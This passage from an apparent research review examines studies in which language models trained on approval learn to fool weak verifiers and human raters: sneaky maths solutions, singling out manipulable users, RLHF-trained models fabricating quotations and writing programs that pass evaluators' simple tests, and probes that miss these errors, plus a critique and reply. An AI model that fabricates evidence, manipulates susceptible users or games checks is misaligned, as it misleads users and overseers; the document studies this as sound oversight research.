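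After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run. The collapse generally came later in the following rounds, and some verifiers eventually lasted all 8,000 steps. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds to last that long and let the prover reach a higher accuracy before any decline. Retraining helped verifiers between roughly a 300th and a hundredth of the prover's size the most. It helped smaller ones, and one as large as the prover, less.

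This is close to a direct test of whether a model learns to target its evaluator. The policy wrote its own answers, the judge was weaker, training rewarded only the judge's score, and the researchers checked throughout whether the answers were correct. Wang's experiments with language-model judges gave similar but less dramatic results.

It is less clear how far the result applies to real RLHF. Kirchner and colleagues used only a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and they deliberately trained past the point where a developer with access to the correct answers would have stopped. Their remedy also needs those answers, because someone has to label the solutions that fooled the verifier. Because they varied the size of the verifier but not the prover, the experiment shows that a weak judge is easier to exploit than a somewhat stronger one. It doesn't directly show that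 a more capable policy exploits a given judge more.

A second test supports the finding about judges. The researchers took the verifiers from each round of the game with roles and trained new provers purely to attack them. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding for several more rounds when the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size.

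In the game with roles, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, a judge's safety depends on how predictable its errors are as well as how capable it is, and the same concern applies to human supervisors.

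### Do the same errors fool people?

The wrong solutions that got past the verifier changed a lot during the game. One from the first round concerns John, who takes three exams in three hours, with 45 minutes on the first and twice as long on the second. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, turns three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts one from the other to get 33 minutes for the third exam. The verifier scored it highly, but most adults would see that something was wrong. (The answer is 45.)

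A solution from a later round works out how much two flatmates should each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It adds up the rooms correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and has each flatmate pay $100 instead of $75. The later steps are consistent with the wrong division, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

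GPT-4's passage-by-passage grades of the solutions showed the same pattern. In later rounds, the worst passage of a wrong solution still got a very low grade, but the average grade rose. By then the errors were confined to a single spot, where a strong model could still detect them.

Kirchner and colleagues report that people also became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. This is the finding that bears most directly on whether small-model experiments can stand in for human ones, but it comes from a small pilot. Ten contractors had a minute per solution, and they labelled a fairly high share correctly despite the decline. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers call the data potentially flawed because the contractors could have learned or grown tired along the way. Learning can't easily explain the decline, since it should have made them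 more accurate, but fatigue could.

The main human study was much larger and better designed, but it didn't include sneaky solutions. 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions from the different provers, shown in random order. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these as well as they had judged the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. This is good evidence that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check, but the evidence that errors which fool a small model also fool people is much weaker.

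The pilot also included solutions from the model trained on score alone, a setup closer to RLHF. The accuracy of the contractors' judgements didn't change significantly over three rounds. With only ten people, this result can at most rule out a large effect.

If the decline with sneaky solutions is real, it bears on which errors transfer from a small verifier to people. John's exams show that a small model can have blind spots no attentive adult would share. Retraining removes those first, and the remaining errors have to be harder for the verifier, and perhaps for anyone, to see. An experiment with a fixed weak judge could therefore show dramatic exploitation through errors that people would catch at once. Researchers would learn more about human oversight from the errors that still fool a judge after several rounds of retraining, and they would have to show those errors to people.

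The time limits also matter, because someone with ten minutes and a calculator would find the mistake about the paint. The pilot is therefore better evidence about hurried raters, who provide much of the feedback in RLHF, than about the best checks people can make.

### Learning which users to mislead

All these experiments treat the judges as interchangeable. But an assistant with millions of users gets feedback from different kinds of people, and it can learn to treat them differently. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models learned to single out the few users who were open to manipulation.

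An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose one user in a hundred gives top marks to an assistant that encourages a harmful habit, and the other 99 give it low marks. An assistant that encourages the habit in everyone gets a low average. An assistant that encourages it only in the susceptible user, and behaves well with everyone else, gets a slightly higher average than one that always behaves well. Training on approval therefore favours this selective behaviour, as long as the assistant can identify the susceptible user from something in the conversation.

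This kind of exploitation is also hard to catch. If the policy misbehaves in 1% of conversations, the 60 random checks from the previous section would miss it about 55% of the time, and average ratings would hardly change.

The gap in ability may matter differently here. A more capable policy should be better at telling from a few messages which users it can sway, and those users may be as good as anyone else at judging most things. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what a policy can learn when such users exist and reward the behaviour, but not how many real users are like that.

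### What "weak-to-strong deception" measures

Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels might look aligned where its supervisor can judge and misbehave where it can't. They found this behavior, which they call weak-to-strong deception, in all their settings. According to the summary in *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), it became worse as the capability gap grew. Yang and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, bootstrapping through models of intermediate size, which Burns and colleagues had used in chess.

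This would be the clearest evidence yet that the problem grows with ability, if the measure of "deception" used here shows that a stronger model aims at its supervisor's blind spots. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) fully defines a closely related measure.

The supervisor was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. The data came from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Each example had a prompt, two ready-made responses and a human label for the better or safer one. The supervisor trained on 5,000 human labels and then labelled 5,000 new pairs. The student trained on the supervisor's labels, and the researchers tested both models on another 5,000 pairs with human labels.

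To compare the two models, they calculated each one's confidence in the human label. They took the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each response, subtracted the other response's average from the preferred one's, and put the difference through the formula used earlier for raters' preferences. A value above 0.5 means that the model agrees with the human label. The blind-spot score then counts a particular kind of error:

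blind-spot score = (pairs where the strong model's confidence is below 0.5 − τ and the weak model's is within τ of 0.5) / (all pairs that the strong model gets wrong)

The main results use τ = 0.25. A pair counts if the strong model's confidence in the human label is below 25% and the weak model's is between 25% and 75%. For example, a pair counts if the strong model's difference is −1.5 (18% confidence) and the weak model's is −0.2 (45% confidence).

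Osooli and colleagues compared four pipelines, combining two ways of training the supervisor with two ways of training the student. They trained the supervisor with either supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses or RLHF. They trained the student with either supervised fine-tuning on the responses the supervisor preferred or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but fits the reward model to the supervisor's labels.

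| Supervisor's training | Student's training | Blind-spot score, PKU-SafeRLHF | Blind-spot score, HH-RLHF | Student's error rate (PKU, HH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% | 50%, 50% |
| Fine-tuning | RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% | 50%, 56% |
| RLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% | 50%, 50% |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% | 47%, 54% |

With the same supervisor and dataset, the score was higher after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning in all four comparisons. We would expect this if optimizing for a weak supervisor's approval encouraged errors in its blind spots, but the score can't establish that it does, for several reasons.

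Osooli and colleagues use "blind spot" to mean a case where the weak model is undecided, rather than one where it reliably approves the error. An undecided evaluator rewards the wrong answer little more than the right one, whereas an evaluator that confidently approves the wrong answer rewards it much more. Their main score leaves out pairs on which both models are confidently wrong, since the student may have inherited those errors, but a broader score includes them. For the RLHF and RLAIF combination on HH-RLHF, the broader score is 30%. The weak model was also confidently wrong in about three-quarters of those cases, which looks more like the student copying errors than seeking them.

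The test also uses existing responses that the student didn't write, so the supervisor doesn't judge the student's own writing in it. But RLAIF trains the student to produce outputs that score well, so targeting may have happened during training, though the researchers would have had to examine those outputs to see it. A confident mistake about someone else's text isn't deceptive by the definition in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, because it doesn't make the evaluator overrate the student.

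Training could raise the score by making the student more confident about everything. More of its errors would then be confident ones, including those in the region where the weak model is unsure. To distinguish this from targeting, one would need to know whether confident errors became more common there than where the weak model is confidently right. Osooli and colleagues found that the score rose with the variance of the student's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one. They treat this as an exploratory warning sign, but greater overall confidence would also produce it.

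The error rates are also a problem. The students disagreed with the human label on 47 to 56% of pairs, which is no better than chance in most settings. By this measure they hadn't learned the preference, so their errors are hard to interpret as departures from it. The log-probability of a response depends on how typical its wording is for the model, so a high value may well not reflect a preference for the response.

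The 45.7% figure needs particular caution. For that setting, Osooli and colleagues report that the student's confidence over the 5,000 test pairs averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.117. But they also report counts that put at least 847 of those values below 0.2, including at least 442 below 0.1, which would require a standard deviation of at least 0.147. One of the reported results must be wrong or refer to different data.

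This kind of score can rise even while a model improves. Suppose one student makes 1,000 errors, 100 of them confident errors in the region where its supervisor is unsure. A more capable student makes only 400 errors, 80 of them of that kind. The score doubles from 10% to 20%, although the more capable student makes fewer errors both of that kind and overall. A more capable student will tend to correct the easy errors first, and the supervisor was often sure and right about those. An increase with the capability gap, such as the one Yang and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence of growing exploitation unless the number of such errors rises too.

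Osooli and colleagues also derive a limit on how badly a student can do:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

This limit is much looser than the inequality of Charikar and colleagues. In the earlier example with an error of 5 and a misfit of 4, their inequality guarantees an error of at most 1, while the new limit is 17.9. The new limit assumes nothing about how the student learned, so it has to allow for disagreement that increases the error. Neither covers the different responses that a strong policy trained on approval might write.

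This doesn't mean the students were safe. The higher scores after reinforcement learning are a good reason to repeat the experiment with the supervisor judging the students' own outputs.

### Wider gaps in ability

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the capability gap. They rated models on the Elo scale, used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player. According to Coffey and colleagues, the study compared general ability with success at oversight in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a game called Wargames.

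The relation between general ability and oversight varied a lot between the games, with some favouring the overseer and others the model being overseen. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for how large a gap in ability people can safely supervise. A judge with much less general ability than the model might still do well at a task where checking is easy, as in the comparison of writing and rating answers for InstructGPT.

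Engels and colleagues also studied chains in which a weaker overseer supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Even with these chains, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer. The experiments were games that one side won and the other lost, so oversight failed when the stronger side won. A policy trained on approval doesn't have to defeat an opponent, and correct work is often the easiest way for it to get approval.

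## 2024: a human study finds wrong answers more convincing after RLHF

The small pilot by Kirchner and colleagues left open whether people also miss the errors that an automatic judge misses. Wen and colleagues tested this in a larger human study the same year. They trained two language models with RLHF and paid people for about 150 hours of work judging outputs from before and after the training. The trained models' outputs were hardly more often correct, but the evaluators approved more of them and misjudged more of them.

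### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call this effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for unintended. It occurs when training makes a model better at convincing people that it is right, even when it is wrong, though the developers did nothing to encourage this. In intended sophistry, researchers induce misleading behaviour on purpose to study it. Wen and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the reward, the fine-tuning data or the prompt steered the model towards bad behaviour.

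By this test, the misleading behaviour in three earlier studies was intended. Sharma and colleagues (2023) used ordinary training but prompted the model to deceive the human participants. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned "sleeper agents" to write subtly vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rewards designed to be exploitable. A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that a model would start misleading people without such help.

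Other researchers had already found unintended exploitation that people notice. One model learned to write barely readable summaries that scored well on an automatic measure. Wen and colleagues consider this less harmful and easier to learn, since training acts directly on the automatic score. Their own models never trained on the verdicts of the people in the study, so to fool them, a model had to learn something from the automatic reward that also works on human readers.

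### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, the reading benchmark from the sandwiching and debate experiments. The researchers kept two of each question's four options, the correct one and the wrong one that human readers had chosen most often. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers.

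The second task used APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. Each unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output.

Both models had 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For APPS, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then optimized these starting policies with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm against one of three rewards.

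The task-specific reward model for QuALITY was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments. Khan and colleagues had collected these judgements for their debate experiments. The general reward model was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies. Developers widely use the site's ratings to compare chatbots.

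Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they wrote a rule to imitate their evaluators. In a pilot, the evaluators had tested each program on an average of 2.4 simple inputs. The rule therefore gives a program full reward if it passes the two simplest unit tests, meaning the two that the starting policy's programs passed most often. The researchers later found a correlation of 0.59 between the rule and the evaluators' actual verdicts. The correlation was 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts, and only 0.49 between the evaluators' verdicts and the ground truth.

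The paper describes this training as standard practice, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later disputed this. Even on the paper's own account, "unintended" describes the programming reward less well than the other two, because the researchers wrote it to copy a weakness they had seen in their evaluators. Still, it predicts those evaluators' judgments nearly as well as another evaluator would, so it is a reasonable substitute for a reward model trained on their ratings.

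### The evaluators and their pay

For QuALITY, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience. After a training phase, they dismissed people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining evaluators, 35 for QuALITY and 10 for programming, were therefore less gullible than the original recruits.

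Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer to a QuALITY question was right, with the passage, the question and the model's argument on screen. That is too short to read a whole story, so most evaluators could only have searched for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into ChatGPT. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

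Evaluators gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict on a QuALITY answer earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. The programmers' pay also depended on the confidence they stated:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

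This scheme rewards people for overstating their confidence. A programmer who is 60% sure of a verdict would earn an average of $5.80 for claiming to be certain, $3.20 for claiming 75% and $2 for saying they are unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure verdicts, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability. This problem affects the main results less because they depend only on whether the evaluator approved the output.

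### Approval rose and accuracy fell

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness did not rise much in any of the three cases, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have concluded that all three training runs had worked.

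The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators must have found the new wrong outputs more convincing than the old ones. Each rate is based on only about 100 questions, so the difference between two rates has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, but all three increases are larger than that.

The two QuALITY rewards raised the false positive rate by almost the same amount, 24.1 and 23.5 points, even though one reward model was trained on judgements of QuALITY arguments and the other on chatbot users' preferences across all kinds of requests. This suggests that the general reward taught the model a way of writing that people find convincing even on an unrelated task.

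The table also indirectly shows which kind of mistake the evaluators made more often. As shares of all outputs, approval equals correctness plus wrong approvals minus wrong rejections, and the error rate equals wrong approvals plus wrong rejections. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4 and the error rate by 7.4. Wrong approvals must therefore have risen by 9.3 points and wrong rejections fallen by 1.9. If correctness in programming stayed about the same, nearly all of the increase in errors there came from approving wrong programs.

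With the task-specific reward, by contrast, wrong approvals and wrong rejections both rose, by about 11 and 5 points respectively, on the same assumption about correctness. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of the wrong rejections may have been unsure verdicts, which count as rejections, so people may have actively chosen the wrong side less often than that. Still, the result doesn't fit a model that simply became more persuasive.

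After RLHF, evaluators were also more confident in their mistakes, and more of them approved wrong QuALITY answers with 100% confidence. Programmers who approved wrong programs mostly stated 75% confidence. Claiming certainty would have paid them more on average, so they presumably had doubts. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

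### Checks on the evaluators and on the reward

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on outputs from before and after RLHF to check whether a few gullible people could explain the effect. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The p-values for the average increase were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming evidence is the weakest because it comes from ten people and its p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

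Programmers spent slightly longer evaluating the trained model's outputs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. This suggests that the result wasn't due to less effort. Time spent is less informative for QuALITY, because people used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. They didn't give up early, but they may have needed more time for the trained model's arguments.

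In the most useful control, the researchers trained the same starting policies with a ground-truth reward, which a model earned only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Evaluators then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than with the original rewards. So reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the main result, and the training code could improve the models when the reward was accurate.

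The control is more convincing for programming than for QuALITY. Programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. By contrast, Kirchner and colleagues found that people became worse at judging a school maths model trained only on correctness. On QuALITY, the control reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing in training improved the arguments. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which keeps the false positive rate low without making evaluators any better at finding errors.

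### How the answers misled people

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers' funds would increase. Before RLHF, the model argued loosely that publishers would have more money to invest. After RLHF, it produced a long quotation full of economic figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. Wen and colleagues classify the quotation as fabricated. Even if the figures were real, they would describe national economies rather than publishers' income. The evaluator still agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

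The starting policy invented evidence too, but evaluators often noticed that it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented passages supported the chosen answer better. The trained model was also better at choosing real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it.

After RLHF, the model's arguments also contained fewer contradictions. In one example, the model was asked whether the robots in a story feel protective or neutral towards humans, and it wrongly chose neutral both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it cited a description of the robots as kind and helpful, and the evaluator replied that this isn't neutral. Afterwards, it quoted a passage about machines that move predictably and can only obey, and the evaluator found this relevant and logical.

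A published example about a survey of librarians is less clear. The trained model chose the answer saying that the author cites the survey to support his case. But its argument listed the survey's weaknesses, which fits the other answer better, and the evaluator agreed with the model because the author had called the survey too abstract. Wen and colleagues present this as a consistent defence of a wrong answer, but the evaluator may have been confused about which answer the argument supported.

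### A program that passed its evaluator's tests

In the programming examples, wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test that the evaluator tried. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator tried. In one of the problems, the program is given a list of 1s and −1s and a query with two positions. It must answer 1 if the whole list can be rearranged so that the numbers from the first position through the second add up to zero, and 0 otherwise.

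The starting policy's program puts its logic in a short function called "check", which looks only at the two ends of the block. The evaluator could easily see from this function that the program was wrong. The trained model's program has no such function and instead sorts the queries by where they end, keeps a running total of the list, and answers the queries inside nested loops.

Suppose the list is 1, −1, 1, −1. The trained model's program gives these answers:

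| Positions | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 |

The program gets the first two answers right by luck, because it subtracts a single number from its running total when it should count the 1s and −1s. The third answer is wrong because the loop ends before it reaches any query that includes the last position, and the program outputs 0 for the remaining queries. It also outputs its answers in the sorted order, so they can end up in the wrong places. An evaluator who tried only the first two queries would see no problem.

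The evaluator wrote several tests for this program and approved it when it passed them all. But the program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program.

Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more separate paths through the code after RLHF. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on running it, and their simple tests resembled the ones the model had trained on. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. This would be an improvement if the programs were otherwise correct, but it left evaluators with fewer clues that a wrong program was wrong.

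The paper suggests that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that a program that passes two easy tests will usually pass other easy tests. In that case, training could exploit the tests without the model learning anything about the people who write them.

### A probe that found planted flaws but not these

If people can't see the errors, developers might look for signs of them inside the model. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple way to do this. Researchers record the model's activations on a pair of short texts, for example one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far its activations lie along that direction.

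The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agents, whose flaws researchers had planted. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve on the method by training a small neural network on the activations. Even with the best settings they found, it did little or no better than chance on their own model, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the failure.

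The planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Anthropic attributes its result to how clearly sleeper agents' activations indicate whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that these models may be too simple a test. A model trained with RLHF has no trigger to recognize. It may also not represent that its answer is wrong, for instance because it never worked out the right one, in which case a probe has nothing to detect. The experiment can't distinguish this from the more worrying possibility that the model does represent the error, but in a form this probe misses.

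### What the study leaves open

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and asked evaluators only whether an output was correct. They expect the effect to extend to other tasks, such as open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering. Evaluators who had to give more detailed feedback might be harder to fool. For example, an evaluator who has to mark the passage that supports each step of an argument might notice that one step has no support.

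The evaluators within each task had similar skills, and the researchers didn't vary the time limits. This makes the result hard to extend to superhuman systems, because the evaluators lacked time more than ability. People with no time limit had set the correct answers for QuALITY, and a programmer with the benchmark's full set of tests would have caught every wrong program. Each task also used only one model size, so the study can't show whether a more capable model would have misled people more.

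The paper warns that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way as the evaluators. This is likely if they spend three minutes on each QuALITY answer, but less likely if they read the whole story.

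## 2025 and 2026: the study is re-examined, and its authors reply

The study by Wen and colleagues appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. A year later, ICLR published a critique by Chandna and colleagues, who argue that bugs in the training code may account for much of the effect. They had initially thought the study clearly demonstrated the problem and wanted to repeat it with AI feedback instead of human feedback, so they started by running the original code.

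They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this study shows whether, or how strongly, ordinary RLHF makes models act on it.

### What the models could see

When Chandna and colleagues reran the QuALITY task with the general reward, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, so the automatic part of the result at first held up. But their trained policies each gave a single letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions, which its developers hadn't known.

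The likely cause was a few lines of code that gave the policy only the first 482 tokens (words and word fragments) of each story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, so the policy received roughly a tenth of a typical one. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at once, but the code's limit was 8.5 times smaller.

Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how many questions the policy could still answer. They gave it the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options. GPT-4o first had to pick the right answer from the full story, and did so for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. It then judged that the shortened story left the answer ambiguous for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

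A policy that knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would be right 56% of the time. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because a shortened story can contain hints without settling the question. Still, the starting policy was already right about 52% of the time, so accuracy could hardly have risen, whatever the reward. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though a reader of the original paper would naturally take the flat accuracy as a sign that it had learned to persuade instead.

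The reward models received even less information, only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument. The task-specific reward model's training data didn't include the stories either. Without the story, the reward models couldn't distinguish invented quotations from real ones, so they had no basis for penalizing the plausible fabrications that later convinced people.

If polished arguments earn more approval whichever option they defend, the formula in the worked example near the start implies that training makes them more common but leaves the ratio of right to wrong answers unchanged. This is close to what Wen and colleagues observed.

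The programming code also cut each problem description to 384 tokens, which removed the end of about a third of them. Chandna and colleagues give the share as both 30% and 35%. The policy's programs were limited to 384 tokens too. A policy that loses reward whenever a program runs out of space may learn to write densely, and one that can't read the whole task may add branches for cases that the missing text might mention. Either habit would make programs harder to read. The limits don't explain as well why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, because a reward for passing two easy tests would encourage that anyway.

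### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the QuALITY setup with the general reward. They made three changes at once:

1. The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
2. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and room for 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2.
3. New prompts asked the policy to reason before answering, where the old ones had asked for the answer first, and asked the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct.

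This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though an appendix gives the rise over training as 36% to 70%. The reward also rose, and the policy's answers were fairly evenly split between A and B.

The starting figure is odd, because guessing scores 50% and this policy could read the whole story. The researchers attribute it mostly to limited fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Early in training, many responses also reached the length limit before giving an answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to finish its answers and use an ability it already had.

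The trained policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody showed those wrong answers to people. Higher accuracy is an improvement, but the false positive rate can rise at the same time, as in the worked example.

A further run kept the new base model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance. Only access to the story differs between this ablation and the repaired run, so access matters a great deal for accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whose access mattered more, because the policy and the reward model lost it together.

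Reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as reward going up while accuracy goes down, didn't return in the ablation, as it should have if the missing story were enough to cause it. The newer model, the new prompts or both probably prevented it, but the researchers didn't test these separately. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which is hard to reconcile with their own ablation. Elsewhere they argue more carefully that if the newer model removed the effect, the effect may not extend to other models, and if the prompts removed it, a small step towards realism was enough to do so.

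The prompts may have been a bigger change than they look. According to them, a program checks the policy's quotations against the story, and the reward model should not trust any that fail. If that program also ran in the ablation, the reward model could recognize a fabricated quotation without seeing the story, which the original reward model couldn't do.

The definition of reward hacking also makes its absence less informative. In the original setup, accuracy fell only from about 52% to 50%, and a policy that starts at chance and can't tell right answers from wrong ones can hardly become less accurate. If its reward rises while its accuracy stays at 50%, it is getting better at winning approval but not at the task, which is what Wen and colleagues mean by unintended sophistry. Only human judgments of the ablated policy's arguments could show whether that happened.

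### What the critics didn't rerun

Chandna and colleagues say the comparisons are missing partly because each run took eight A100 graphics processors about three days, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time. They also didn't repeat the human study. They argue that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so a setup that prevents the first should also prevent the second. The argument is reasonable, but their test for reward-model exploitation would miss a policy that became more accurate and more misleading at the same time.

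They didn't repeat the training with the task-specific reward or the programming training. They see no reason why the task-specific reward would avoid the same problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect in programming.

So the human measurements stand, but the critique raises doubts about why the policies became so convincing and whether better-built training would have the same result.

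### The reply

The study's authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, but that they didn't mean to create a model that deceives people. They call the work a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build with a flaw so that they can study it. They didn't prompt the model to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that misbehaviour isn't intended just because the reward is exploitable, since reward models trained on human preferences are exploitable too.

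They also defended the setup as realistic. Popular training software often truncates inputs, and the leading AI companies may be able to afford long inputs, but many others can't. They hid the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article against every answer. In earlier debate experiments, judges also couldn't see the QuALITY stories.

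Chandna and colleagues object that the paper by Wen and colleagues mentions neither choice, and that the judges in the debate experiments had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The first objection is slightly too strong, because an appendix table in the paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so readers couldn't have worked out the setup from the table.

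The reply is more convincing about the evaluator than about the policy. Hurried raters do skip long sources, but the raters in this study could search the story for a quotation within their three minutes, so they had better access to it than the reward model that stood in for them. A shortage of rating time also doesn't explain why the policy wasn't given the story. A shortage of computing power might, but then the result applies mainly to developers who train models to answer questions about text the models aren't given.

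Calling the study a model organism also weakens one of its main claims. The authors had written that the behaviour emerged from "standard, innocuous practices", and contrasted this with earlier work that designed exploitable rewards. If the study's own flaws were deliberate, that contrast is smaller. The authors still consider the deception unintended but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

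### Which model had the story?

For the question of superhuman AI, which of the two models lacked the missing text matters more than whether its absence was a bug or a choice. In this table, the evaluator is the reward model used in training, not the people in the human study, who always had the story.

| | Evaluator has the story | Evaluator doesn't have the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy has the whole story** | Repaired run: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not run |
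| **Policy has only the beginning** | Not run with a reward model | Original: accuracy went from about 52% to 50%. Ablation: accuracy stayed near chance |

A superhuman AI would know things that its evaluators don't. That case is the top right cell of the table, and nobody tested it. The original human study was closer to the reverse, since the people could read ten times as much of the story as the policy that misled them could.

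An invented example shows why the missing case could turn out differently. Suppose that, to someone who hasn't read the story, the right answer sounds more plausible than the wrong one on 70% of questions, and that the reward model approves whichever answer sounds more plausible. A policy that hasn't read the story starts at 50% accuracy and rises to 70% as it learns to give the more plausible answer. A policy that has read the story might start at 90%, but it earns more reward by switching to the false answer wherever the true one sounds less plausible, so enough training brings it down to 70%.

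The drop could be larger on QuALITY. In Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, language-model judges given neither the story nor any arguments did no better than guessing, so plausibility seems to be a poor guide on these questions. But arguing for the truth may be easier for an informed policy, particularly if a program checks its quotations. Khan and colleagues paired an informed adviser with an uninformed judge, but they assigned the adviser its answer, so their experiment doesn't show which answer a policy would learn to choose.

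The closest evidence for the bottom-left cell of the table is the control in which Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, assuming the control used the same shortened stories. But the reward didn't depend on the argument, so the control can't show how a policy would learn to argue to an evaluator that had read the story.

### How close the programming task comes

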